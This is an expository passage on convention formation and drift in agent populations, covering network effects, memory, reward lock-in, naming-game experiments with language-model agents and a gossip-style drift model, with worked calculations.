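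Consensus takes longest when agents have only nearby contacts. On a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, agents soon form blocks that share a name, and only agents at the edge of a block can change their name. An edge is as likely to move left as right, so it needs about d² rounds to cover a distance of d agents. The time to consensus among N agents therefore grows as N², and a ring of a thousand agents takes a hundred times as long as a ring of a hundred. On a square grid the time grows as N ln N. In three or more dimensions it grows in proportion to N, as in a well-mixed population.

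### When the network leaves the odds unchanged

A ring is slow, but it does not change any name's chance of winning under neutral copying, because all its agents have the same number of contacts. *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) identifies the networks that also leave the chance of winning unchanged when one name has an advantage. In its model, a user of the better name is r times as likely to speak as a user of another name, and speaker i then passes its name to agent j with probability w_ij. The temperature of agent j is the sum of w_ij over all speakers i, which measures how often others overwrite j's name. By the paper's isothermal theorem, the chance of fixation matches that of the well-mixed Moran process at every r if and only if all agents have the same temperature.

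Rings meet this condition, as do grids whose opposite edges join up, but stars do not. In a star with ten leaves, the hub has a temperature of 10 and each leaf a temperature of one tenth. Lieberman and colleagues calculate that a randomly placed newcomer with advantage r on a large star does as well as one with advantage r² in a well-mixed population, so a one per cent advantage has about the effect of a two per cent advantage.

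Other networks cancel selection. In a chain of N agents where each passes its name only to the next, nobody can overwrite the first agent's name, so only that name can take over. A new name introduced at a random position therefore takes over with probability 1/N, whatever its advantage. The same is true of copies that all work from a single template none of them can edit. If two such templates have different names, the population never becomes uniform.

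Keller and Uğurlu (2024) closed a gap in the original proof nearly two decades later, in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*. Lieberman and colleagues had predicted the next change in a name's number of users from that number alone, but on a network the change also depends on where those users are. Keller and Uğurlu showed that on an isothermal network the number is r times as likely to rise as to fall, however the users are arranged. The expected value of r^(−i) therefore stays constant, as in a well-mixed population, and the formula follows for any starting placement.

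The theorem also depends on who starts the exchange and on where the advantage acts. *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes* (Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel, 2015) proved that it holds under the listener rule if users of the better name are less likely to give it up. It fails if listeners prefer that name when they choose among their contacts, and on a ring the discrepancy persists as the population grows. The distinction hardly matters for weak biases. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* proves that, under the listener rule, isothermal and well-mixed populations of the same size agree to first order in the advantage.

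The bias in the file-name example, where copies adopt "index" only nine times in ten, does not raise this difficulty. If all agents have the same number of contacts, each link between a "manifest" user and an "index" user is exactly 1/0.9 times as likely to convert the "index" user as the "manifest" user. The well-mixed odds therefore apply to a ring of copies as well as to a single large team.

### Memory that slows drift and memory that speeds it up

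The effect of memory on drift depends on how an agent uses it. Some copies may pick one item from the past at random. For example, the company that restarts its copies every night could let each new copy open a folder from any earlier day, instead of only the day before. Plants do something similar when their seeds lie dormant for years before sprouting. Kaj, Krone and Lascoux (2001) worked out how such a seed bank affects drift, and *The ancestral process of long-range seed bank models* (Blath, González Casanova and colleagues, 2012) extended their result. If parents come from m generations back on average, drift slows by a factor of m².

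The square arises because two lines of descent must reach the same generation before they can meet. Traced backwards, each line touches one generation in m, so both touch a given generation one time in m². When they do, they have a 1/N chance of reaching the same individual. If new copies choose evenly among the last five days, the average source is three days old, and drift takes nine times as long.

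The seed bank is only an analogy for agents with private memories, because seeds come from the whole population's past, while an agent's record holds only the few items it happened to hear. A similar calculation is still possible if a speaker says a random item from its record of H items and the listener replaces its own oldest item with it. The chosen item is on average (H + 1)/2 rounds old. When two lines of descent are traced back, each move by one line to a new item lands on the other's item with probability 1/(N × H). Together, these two effects make drift H(H + 1)/2 times slower than with a memory of one item. For H = 5, drift is 15 times slower, and a hundred agents need about 1,040 rounds to agree instead of 69.

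Memory strengthens a small bias relative to random drift. If every draw from memory favours "manifest" by one per cent, a memory of five items slows the effect of the bias threefold but slows drift fifteenfold. The bias is then five times as strong relative to drift, and the crossover size falls from about 590 agents to about 120. In effect, drift acts on a population of N × H remembered items.

Very old sources can prevent agreement. Blath and colleagues consider the case where the chance of a source being at least n generations old falls roughly as n^(−α). The square rule holds if α is above 1. If α is between 1/2 and 1, any two lines of descent still meet eventually, but the expected time until they meet is infinite. If α is below 1/2, they may never meet, so two names can persist forever. Copies that search a growing archive of old files could come close to these conditions if they are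 nearly as likely to open an ancient file as a recent one.

Many agents would instead count what they remember and follow the majority. If 60 per cent of the population uses "manifest", an agent that copies one random item chooses it 60 per cent of the time. An agent that sees five independent items and takes the most frequent chooses it with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

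If the whole population does this once per generation, the expected share rises from 60 per cent to 68, then to 81, 95 and 99.9. Near an even split, each generation multiplies a small lead by almost 1.9. In a population of a thousand that makes its first choices by coin toss, one name typically starts about 1.5 percentage points above the expected 50 per cent. Majority copying then brings that name to fixation in about eight generations, whereas random copying in the Wright-Fisher model takes nearly 1,400 to reach fixation.

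Majority copying treats both names alike, a property called label symmetry. If "index" and "manifest" were swapped in every agent's history, the probabilities of choosing them would swap too. Luck can therefore still decide which name wins, but mostly in the first few generations, before the lead has grown too large to reverse.

A name's chance of winning can differ from its starting share even when agents' responses to their histories favour neither name. Suppose that a hundred agents with empty memories each choose "manifest" with probability 0.6. Under neutral copying, "manifest" would win 60 per cent of runs. If the agents instead follow the majority of five remembered items, it wins roughly 95 per cent, because in most runs it has a clear lead after the first choices. An experimenter who finds a collective bias like this has to measure how agents respond to their histories before attributing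 it to a hidden preference in those responses.

### How rewards lock a convention in

Rewards for matching give an agent a reason to follow the majority. In the naming game a match earns 100 points and a mismatch costs 50. If a share p of possible partners uses "manifest", choosing it earns on average

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

points, and choosing "index" earns 150(1 − p) − 50. The more common name pays better however slight its lead, so an agent that maximises its expected score picks it every time. An agent that responds less sharply may still pick it more often than its share of the population warrants.

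A bias towards the majority is enough to create stable end states. Let f(p) be the probability that an agent chooses "manifest" when its share is p. Under neutral copying, f(p) = p. If f(p) is greater than p whenever "manifest" is ahead, and less than p whenever it is behind, the expected share moves away from one half and towards 0 or 1. The expected share doesn't change at an even split, but any small lead tends to grow. When nine of ten copies use "manifest", an agent that copies at random picks the minority name one time in ten, while an agent that follows the majority of five random items picks it less than one time in a hundred.

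Occasional mistakes can still overturn such a convention if enough of them coincide. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied populations in which agents move towards the action with the highest current payoff but occasionally make mistakes. In their analysis, the time it takes to switch conventions depends mainly on how many simultaneous mistakes the switch requires. If each agent errs with a small probability ε, and m mistakes have to coincide, the waiting time grows roughly as 1/ε^m.

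Conventions can last for many periods even in small groups. Suppose that in every period all agents choose the name that most of them used in the period before, but each makes a mistake one time in a hundred. The convention changes only if a majority errs in the same period.

| Group size | Mistakes needed at once | Average wait for a change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3,400 periods |
| 5 | 3 | 100,000 periods |
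| 7 | 4 | 2.9 million periods |
| 9 | 5 | 82 million periods |
| 11 | 6 | 2.3 billion periods |

*How long a convention lasts when agents follow the majority and err one per cent of the time*

Under neutral copying with the same error rate, the common name is replaced about once every hundred rounds, whatever the group size. Under majority copying, adding two agents makes the wait for a replacement about 30 times longer. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the wait in a group of eleven becomes about a million times longer. The exact figures depend on how quickly agents correct themselves. If they revise their choices one at a time, mistakes can accumulate before anyone corrects them, and the wait is shorter.

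Lock-in can occur while a population is still split between two names. Suppose that agents are arranged in a ring and each switches only if both of its neighbours use the other name. An agent at the edge of a block of two or more has one neighbour that shares its name, so it doesn't switch, and the block stays as it is. Rewards for matching can thus preserve two local conventions, whereas under neutral copying the edges of the blocks would move at random until the whole ring used one name.

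Agents that never give way disturb a convention differently from agents that make random errors. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated ordinary agents that choose whichever option they have seen most often among their neighbours, counting the current step and a fixed number of earlier ones. Memory slows change in this model because the old convention still fills an agent's record after its neighbours have begun to switch. They then added a committed minority that always used the other option and could swap places with its neighbours. Given enough time, the minority converted the whole population in many of the configurations tested, and its mobility sped this up more than any other factor. A few copies instructed to always use a different name may therefore quickly overturn a convention that would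 survive billions of periods of random error.

In the long run, rare mistakes also favour some conventions over others. Peyton Young analysed this in 1993 with agents that respond to incomplete information about past play. If nobody makes mistakes, any of the game's pure equilibria can become the convention, as Bokrantz explains in an essay on the model. If mistakes occur, no convention is permanent. Young called a state stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. Two equally rewarding names are both stochastically stable. If their rewards differ, the population ends up spending almost all its time with the name that takes more mistakes to dislodge.

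*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies stochastic stability to populations of AI agents that follow written principles about sharing their output with humans. One set of principles resists any rare deviant in a very large population but is not stochastically stable in a finite one, because its followers do badly once they are in the minority.

Stochastic stability is a poor guide, however, to which convention a group will have within any realistic period. Suppose that eleven copies earn 200 points for matching on "manifest" and still only 100 for matching on "index". Choosing "manifest" now earns more on average whenever more than 37.5 per cent of the group uses it. Five simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the group from "index" to "manifest", while the reverse takes seven. With a one per cent error rate, the group spends more than 99.99 per cent of its time on "manifest" in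 the very long run. But if the first few choices happen to establish "index", the reward for matching keeps the group there for about 23 million periods on average, far longer than anyone would run the copies.

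## Naming-game experiments with language models

People playing the naming game can agree on a name without knowing they are part of a group. In the experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, each player had 20 seconds to type any name for a pictured face, and afterwards saw only their own answer and their partner's. In well-mixed groups of 24, everyone used the same name once each person had played 20 to 22 times. A group of 96 needed about as many plays per person. When players had only four fixed partners, no name spread to more than 45 per cent of the group.

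Neutral drift doesn't explain why the larger group agreed as fast as the smaller one. If N players all start with different names and copying is neutral, fixation takes about N rounds on average, so 96 people should need four times as long as 24. Centola and Baronchelli explain the speed with the minimal naming game. Each agent keeps a list of names it has heard, and a speaker says a random name from its list. If the listener's list already contains that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise the listener adds it. A name that gets ahead produces more matches, and every match deletes some of its rivals, so the number of rounds needed for agreement is proportional to √N. As with majority copying, chance affects which name wins mostly at the start. About 95 per cent of the players' choices were consistent with these rules.

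The human experiment could not show whether all names had the same chance of winning. When players could type any name, the candidates differed between trials, and most groups came up with more names than they had members. In one well-mixed trial, players chose from a fixed list of ten popular American girls' names, which each player saw in a different order. That group converged like the others, but one run is not enough to detect a bias towards any of the ten. Using copies of a language model makes it practical to repeat the game dozens of times with the same list.

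### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the naming game with four models: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in its 70-billion-parameter version, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard setup used 24 copies of one model, a list of ten letters and a memory length of five. The researchers prompted the models to choose a letter for "Player 1" before giving any reasons, so the models did not write out reasoning first. In a separate test, the models mostly answered questions about the rules, history and scores correctly, although Llama 2 was poor at counting past choices.

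Populations of all four models reached agreement, and all but Llama 2's did so within 15 rounds. This speed is weak evidence against drift because the populations had only 24 agents. At that size, neutral copying of ten equally likely names would take about 22 rounds on average, and perhaps fewer if both partners learn from each interaction. A check with 200 Llama 3 agents provides stronger evidence, since they agreed in a similar number of rounds, whereas neutral copying would have taken about 190. The success rates also followed the curve that the minimal naming game predicts. The agents evidently reinforce whichever name is ahead, as expected when matching earns a reward.

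In another check, Llama 3 agents still reached agreement when they could choose from all 26 letters of the alphabet. They systematically settled on "A" because agents with an empty record already picked it far more often than any other letter, so chance did not determine which letter won.

The standard list of ten letters left out "A", and the winning letter varied from run to run. Some letters won much more often than the one run in ten expected by chance, and the most frequent winners differed between models. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the results only weakly meet their rerun criterion for a norm.

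Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether the agents had favoured these letters from the start. They collected thousands of first choices from agents with empty records and checked whether the ten letters came up equally often. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents had significant preferences among the letters, while Llama 2 and Claude agents did not. Yet with all four models, populations settled on some letters more often than others, including some that agents seldom picked first.

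### The rerun test with two names

The winners are easier to compare with a fair lottery when there are only two names. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran 40 populations of 24 agents for each of the combinations below. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as uneven, in either direction, if both names were equally likely to win.

| Model | Winner and loser | Runs won | p-value | Winner's share of first moves |
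|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | M, Q | 40 of 40 | 2 in a trillion | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 | X, Y | 40 of 40 | 2 in a trillion | not reported |
| Llama 3 | Alice, Bob | 40 of 40 | 2 in a trillion | not reported |
| Llama 3 | F, J | 24 of 40 | 0.27 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 | M, Q | 40 of 40 | 2 in a trillion | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 | M, Q | 36 of 40 | 2 in ten million | 50.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M, Q | 26 of 40 | 0.08 | 50.2% |

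*Winners in the two-name game. The p-values follow from the published tallies. The first-move share for Llama 2 assumes that the 4,090 first picks of Q in the supplement are a misprint for 4,990, which fits the reported sample of 10,000.*

Of the four pairs that Llama 3 played, only F against J is consistent with a fair lottery. F won 24 of the 40 runs, and two equal names would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time. But 40 runs cannot establish that the letters are equal, since F's true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere between about 43 and 75 per cent. If 24 agents followed the Moran process, a 75 per cent chance would correspond to an advantage of almost ten per cent per copying event, which would decide practically every run in a group of 200. F against J may therefore look like a lottery only because the group is small. *Group size effects and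 collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examines how such outcomes change as the group grows.

In the other three pairs, the two names did not have equal chances of winning. This could happen without a collective bias if the agents preferred the winner before they had any history and following the majority amplified that preference. An initial preference does not explain M's advantage over Q, however, because Llama 3 picked M in 2,435 of 5,000 trials with an empty record, slightly less than half. Neutral copying would have given M about 49 per cent of the runs, and majority copying would have helped Q at least as often as M. Something in how the agents respond to their histories must have favoured M.

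Flint Ashery and colleagues present X against Y and Alice against Bob as further examples of a bias that emerges among initially neutral agents, but their supplement gives first-move counts only for M and Q, so the explanation for these two pairs remains open. Alice usually comes before Bob in cryptography examples, so a preference for Alice on the first move would not be surprising. Pairs of random six-character strings provide better evidence. The researchers used only pairs with first-move probabilities within about one percentage point of 50%, and ran 20 populations of Llama 3 agents on each pair. The populations still favoured particular strings.

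Flint Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias in all four models, but the evidence is much weaker for Claude than for the Llama models. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would occur about eight per cent of the time.

### A bias that appears only with a history

With Llama 3.1, M can win every run even though a fresh agent favours neither letter. An agent whose first interaction was a match repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. These responses explain why the group agrees, but they hardly favour either letter. If all four possible first interactions are equally likely, an agent picks M 48.7 per cent of the time in its second interaction.

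The asymmetry appears in the third interaction. Suppose an agent first played Q against a partner's M, then played M against a partner's Q. It now picks Q with probability 0.451. An agent with the opposite record, M against Q and then Q against M, picks M with probability 0.848. Under label symmetry, these two probabilities would be equal.

A mismatch after an earlier success has a similar effect. An agent that matched on Q and then met a partner using M switches to M 94 per cent of the time, while an agent that matched on M and then met a partner using Q switches to Q only 84 per cent of the time. Over the eight most common histories, the probability of choosing M in the third interaction is 56.3 per cent. Agents then encounter M more often and match on it more often, so its lead grows.

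In population genetics terms, this is selection. Unlike an ordinary preference, it does not show up in tests of a copy with an empty context. Even the second interaction would have been misleading, because the average then leaned slightly towards Q. Finding the bias requires testing agents with the histories that arise in the game.

The bias does not seem to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurement with two random strings, using the version of Llama 3.1 without this training. The model chose one string 50.6 per cent of the time with an empty record and 63 per cent after one interaction.

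### How firmly a group holds a name

A name that wins easily may also be hard to displace. Critical mass measures this difficulty. It is the smallest number of committed agents, which always use the other name, needed to convert everyone else. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave every ordinary agent a record of only successful matches on one letter, then added committed agents until the group switched. For most of the models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds.

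| Model | Group size | Needed to displace M | Needed to displace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |

*Critical mass in the two-name game*

In a large group of agents that follow the majority of five remembered choices, a committed share of about 17 per cent is enough to displace either name. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Displacing a name among Llama 2 agents takes a much larger share. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, a single agent that always chooses M is enough to displace Q, but these agents had a memory length of only three, so the comparison between models is rough.

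The two letters are easier to compare within one model. If the response rule treats both names alike, both should have the same critical mass. Claude meets this condition, which fits its fairly even record of wins. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 agents that all start with Q drift away from it and settle on M, even without committed agents. Their agreement on Q is fixation without lock-in, and a mismatch from ordinary sampling is enough to start the change.

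### Recall or interaction

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may be reproducing published research. The models' training data probably includes studies of coordination games. An agent that recognises the game could therefore reproduce the known result, and its choices would look the same as those of an agent that adapts to its partners. Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the game resembled, what to do after a success, and how play would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that play would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that because the program keeps only the last matched name in an agent's inventory, later matches on that name are more likely and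 repeating it is trivial.

Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why some win more often. They asked eight models, five times each, whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent that imagines a single partner is unlikely to be following a script for how populations agree. Another argument is that a small committed minority could not have won over agents that simply knew to stick with an established name.

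Barrie and Törnberg's survey shows that models know the relevant theory, but a model can know a theory without using it to choose a letter. The reply shows that the outcome depends on what the agents observe, though it does not rule out that they learned from published games to repeat a success and switch after a failure. That possibility matters for anyone who wants to treat the agents as a model of human society, but less for whether luck or bias determines the winning letter, because nothing in the research on naming games implies that M should beat Q. Recalling that research could explain why the group agrees, but not why the same letter won 40 times out of 40.

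Researchers can separate recall of published results from adaptation to rewards by making mismatches earn points and matches lose them. Agents that adapt should then avoid agreement, while agents that recall the published outcome should still converge. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, included this change in tests of twelve openly available models, with the usual 24 agents and ten names, and reports that rewarding mismatches did not reverse the formation of conventions.

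This seems to support Barrie and Törnberg, but copies can also agree because they all prefer the same name, without a script or any influence on each other. Bin Tareaf's standard version showed every agent the names in the same order. With five of the models, both agents chose the first name in the list in all of the first twenty interactions. Most of these agents had no history yet, so they could hardly have learned the name from each other.

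When each agent received the list in its own random order, the same five models took 75 to 129 interactions, or about three to five rounds, to reach a convention. They still settled on the same name as before, which suggests that they share a preference for the name itself as well as for whichever name comes first in the list. The original experiment had avoided the effect of list order by using freshly shuffled lists.

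A decisive experiment would reward mismatches, shuffle the list at every turn, and use only names that a fresh copy chooses equally often. Agents could then no longer agree just because they share a first-move preference, so continued agreement would be much stronger evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs and shuffled the lists, but in separate tests. The study found that whether a model could name the game when asked did not predict any of its behaviour, which weakens the case for recall.

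Barrie and Törnberg would prefer a completely new game, because disguising the names does not hide the structure of the old one. Another approach is to leave out the payoffs, as in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). The listener sees its own list of words and a word from the speaker, and only answers yes or no to adding the new word to its list. There is no mention of players or points for the model to recognise, so the objection about training data applies less. But after a yes, the program makes both agents delete all their other words. Much of the pressure towards agreement therefore comes from the program, which makes this version more open to the objection about built-in rules.

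### Newer models

The four models in the original experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Even successive versions of a model can behave differently. Llama 3 agents sometimes keep Q until someone challenges it, whereas Llama 3.1 agents abandon it unprompted. The published tallies are therefore a poor guide to which names current models favour, or how strongly.

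Bin Tareaf's replication is more recent, but it tested only models small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card, so it does not establish how the most capable models of 2026 behave. Ten of its twelve models formed conventions in most or all runs, and the other two never did. Small changes to the prompt could reverse these results. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, but in none when the same description appeared as a table. A small version of Llama 3.1 went from never forming a convention to always forming one when the prompt gave its agents a self-interested character.

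Critical mass again varied widely between models. Two models changed their convention when 20 per cent of the agents were committed to another name, and five needed 30 or 40 per cent. Two more did not change even at 40 per cent, the largest share tested. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses the same payoffs and ten letters but places 16 agents on fixed networks, where each can meet only three others.

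*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixes different models in one population, using models from seven families. The population adopts the stronger model's choice of name, and within a family, stronger models have more influence. The paper explains this by language models' tendency to say whichever name is most common in their memory, which larger models do more consistently. If this also holds when every agent is a copy of the same model, a name's early lead should grow faster among copies of a large model than among copies of a small one. The first few choices would then matter more, whether they reflect luck or a first-move preference that all the copies share.

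## A drift model of language-model agents and its test

A reward for matching helps whichever name is ahead, so the naming game cannot show how copies of a model would drift without the reward. Tanaka removed it and studied agents that only pick names and hear each other's picks. In the resulting model, which Tanaka calls Quantized Simplex Gossip, each agent holds a probability for every name and shifts those probabilities each time it hears a name, whereas an agent in the Moran process holds a single name and swaps it for another.

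### The model step by step

The model has N agents and K possible labels. Agent i has a list of probabilities, x_i, one for each label. In the neutral case, every probability starts at 1/K. Each interaction has three steps.

1. A random draw picks two different agents, a speaker S and a listener L.
2. The speaker draws m labels independently from its own probabilities and sends them. The message y records the share of each label among the m.
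3. The listener moves a fraction α of the way towards the message, so that x_L becomes (1 − α)x_L + αy. The speaker's probabilities stay the same.

Suppose α = 0.2 and a listener is equally likely to say "manifest" or "index". Hearing "manifest" raises its probability of saying "manifest" to 60 per cent, and hearing "index" next lowers it to 48 per cent. This is slightly below the initial 50 per cent because the latest label counts most. If α is 1 and the speaker sends one label, the listener adopts that label outright, so once every agent has listened, the model is the Moran process without self-copying.

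Physicists and a linguist had built nearly the same model for human speech two decades earlier. Baxter, Blythe and colleagues, in *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, gave each speaker a probability for every variant of a word or sound. Two speakers meet, each utters a fixed number of randomly drawn variants, and both adjust their probabilities slightly. Because speakers learn from their own utterances as well as the other person's, even a speaker who ignores everyone else will drift. Baxter and colleagues showed that the variants in that speaker's repertoire then behave like gene variants in a Wright-Fisher population. A copy that rereads its own files could drift alone in the same way. Tanaka's model excludes this because its speakers do not learn from what they say.

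### Why samples break the symmetry

An evenly divided population stays evenly divided if speakers send their whole lists of probabilities, because each listener already has the same list. If the agents start with different lists, exchanging lists evens out the differences. If the population leans 60 to 40 towards "manifest", every agent ends up leaning about 60 to 40, and the population doesn't settle on either name.

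Agents that exchange numerical opinions come close to this case, because an undecided agent can send "50" instead of picking a side. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, had agents rate claims from 0 to 100 and see each other's ratings. On four debatable issues, groups built from each of four models ended close to their starting average, with a pull away from it of at most 1.5 points on average.

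A sampled label, by contrast, always moves an evenly divided listener away from one half. These moves cancel out over many reruns, so the expected share of each label stays constant, as in the Moran process. Within a single run, however, they can build on each other.

Tanaka measures the resulting lead with a quantity U, the sum of the squares of the entries of x̄, the average of all the agents' lists. U is 1/K if the population uses all labels equally and 1 if everyone always uses the same one. With two labels, a 60 to 40 lead gives a U of 0.52 whichever label is ahead, so U can rise on average even though no label gains on average.

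An interaction changes x̄ by (α/N)(y − x_L), because only one agent in N moves. Squaring the new average gives

ΔU = (2α/N) x̄·(y − x_L) + (α²/N²) |y − x_L|²

The dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The first term averages to zero, because a random speaker's message and a random listener's list both equal x̄ on average. The second term is a square and cannot be negative. At the even start, a message with one label differs from the listener's list by 1 − 1/K for that label and by −1/K for each of the others. The squares of these differences add up to

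(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K² = 1 − 1/K

With m labels, the message represents the speaker's probabilities more accurately, and the expected square is m times smaller. The expected push towards agreement in the first interaction is therefore

α²(1 − 1/K) / (mN²)

For 24 agents, ten labels, one label per message and α = 0.2, this is 0.0000625, starting from a U of 0.1.

The first push makes the listener more likely to use one label, but every other agent still uses all ten equally, so no two agents are more likely to match than before. U rises only because the listener's own choices have become more consistent. Agreement between agents begins to grow when that listener speaks and passes its preference on to another agent.

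Later in the run, the speaker's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the sum of its squared label probabilities, replaces 1 − 1/K. It equals 0.5 for an agent equally likely to choose either of two labels and 0.02 for one that has a 99 per cent chance of choosing one of them, so agents that are nearly certain add almost no new randomness.

### How long agreement takes

If all agents have similar probabilities at any given time, the expected push is α²(1 − U)/(mN²). Each interaction then closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to full agreement, which gives the curve

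U(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/K) × e^(−α²t/(mN²))

after t interactions. Its time scale is mN²/α² interactions, the time in which the gap shrinks to 37 per cent of its initial size. For N = 24, α = 0.2 and m = 1, this is 576/0.04 = 14,400 interactions, or 600 rounds. A population with ten labels would then have a U of 0.67, and it would reach 0.9 after about 1,320 rounds. Drift among agents that move only a fifth of the way would therefore be far too slow to explain the agreement within 15 rounds that Flint Ashery and colleagues saw in most of their rewarded populations.

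Doubling the group quadruples the number of interactions and doubles the number of rounds. Sending two labels instead of one also doubles the time. Halving α quadruples it, because each message moves the listener by a random step of size α, and the variance of many such steps grows with the square of their size.

Agents do not remain exactly alike, however. Tanaka suggests that their differences slow the process slightly when α is small, but the exact equations for one interaction in the same paper imply that differences speed it up. They make speakers a little less uncertain on average, which weakens the push. They also put more distance between speaker and listener, and this effect is larger. Solving the equations for a large population gives a time scale of

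(N²/α²) × [m(1 − α) + α/2]

For the 24 agents this is 12,960 interactions, ten per cent less than the simple formula gives. At α = 1 the number is N²/2, which agrees with the rate at which Moran populations lose variety. m no longer matters then, because a listener that discards all its earlier information bases all its later choices on one speaker's message, however many labels the message contained.

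### When a small bias decides

Tanaka then adds a bias h, which multiplies a speaker's odds of choosing the favoured label by e^h. With h = 0.01, a speaker who would otherwise choose each label half the time picks the favoured one 50.25 per cent of the time. The listener's rule is unchanged.

Let p be the average probability of the favoured label when there are only two. If the agents are similar, the bias raises p by about

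(α/N) × h × p(1 − p)

per interaction. The variance caused by sampling is about

(α²/(mN²)) × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) cancels when one divides the first expression by the second, so bias and luck have the same relative strength at every share. Their ratio is mNh/α. With Kimura's method, the favoured label's chance of winning from an even start is

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

The exponent reaches an absolute value of 1 when N is α/(m|h|), which Tanaka uses as the crossover size. For h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and m = 1, this is 20 agents, and the favoured label still loses 27 per cent of runs. It wins 95 per cent of runs when there are 59 agents, whereas a one per cent advantage in the Moran process requires about 590. An agent that moves only a fifth of the way towards each message averages over many messages, which removes much of the effect of chance without reducing the bias. A longer memory has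 a similar effect.

Tanaka illustrates the two regimes with groups of 8 and 800 agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". With the same h and α as before, the formula gives the favoured label a 60 per cent chance in the smaller group and near certainty in the larger. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* uses simulations to study the effect of group size.

The formula is an approximation for small α, and it fails at α = 1. For a group of 800 with h = 0.01, it gives the favoured label a 99.97 per cent chance, but the actual chance in the model is 50.25 per cent at every group size. After one message, an agent gives one label a probability of one and the other zero, and the bias cannot change these because it only multiplies the odds. The bias therefore acts only through speakers that have not yet listened to anyone. They raise the favoured label's expected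 share by a quarter of a percentage point, and after that copying is neutral.

The exact equations also cover the cases in between. Messages leave some agents surer than others, and the surer an agent is, the less the bias affects its choice. For a weak bias in a large group, this weaker effect multiplies the exponent by 1 − α, so the crossover size becomes α/((1 − α)m|h|).

| α | Crossover size in Tanaka's formula | With the correction |
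|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 900 |
| 1 | 100 | none |

*Crossover size for h = 0.01 and one label per message*

Where a bias acts therefore matters as much as its size. In the file-name example, the bias against "index" affects listeners, so it still has an effect when every speaker is certain, whereas a bias in what undecided speakers say fades as they make up their minds.

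Tanaka proves that the population ends in complete agreement only for pure copying, where α is 1. When α is smaller, an agent's probability for a label it has once considered never reaches exactly zero. The simulated populations still settled on one label per run, but Tanaka presents this as an observation, not a proven result.

Speakers can also depart from neutrality without favouring any label. Suppose they exaggerate their leanings by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If T is below 1, a speaker that leans 60 to 40 picks the leading label more than 60 per cent of the time, and small leads grow by themselves. Tanaka estimates that this outweighs drift once the group is larger than

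α / (m|1/T − 1|)

With α = 0.2 and one label per message, that is 20 agents for T = 0.99 and 2 for T = 0.9. As with majority copying, luck then matters mostly at the start, and the group agrees much faster than it would by drift alone. Slow, drift-driven agreement therefore happens only if agents' choices match their probabilities almost exactly. If T is above 1, speakers understate their leanings, which keeps the population near an even mixture.

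### How much one message moves a language model

No one sets α in a language model, and the model may not follow a fixed-fraction rule when it responds to a new message. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested something close to this rule with small open models. They showed the models a sequence of 100 coin flips that came up heads 75 per cent of the time in the first half and 25 per cent in the second. After each flip, they recorded the probability the model gave to heads on the next one. A learner that gives all past flips equal weight did not explain these probabilities well, but one that gradually forgets earlier flips fitted them much better, in some cases almost perfectly.

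The forgetting learner keeps a count of heads and a count of tails. Before it adds a new flip, it multiplies both counts by a factor g slightly below 1. If the two counts added up to n before this multiplication, the new flip gets a weight of 1/(1 + gn) in the learner's next estimate. As evidence accumulates, this weight settles at 1 − g, and from then on the learner follows Tanaka's rule with α equal to that weight.

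*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found similar forgetting with die rolls and with numbers scattered around a mean that suddenly changed. Versions of the models trained to follow instructions forgot faster than the base versions. If this carries over to labels, assistants have a larger α than the base models they come from, and their populations drift faster.

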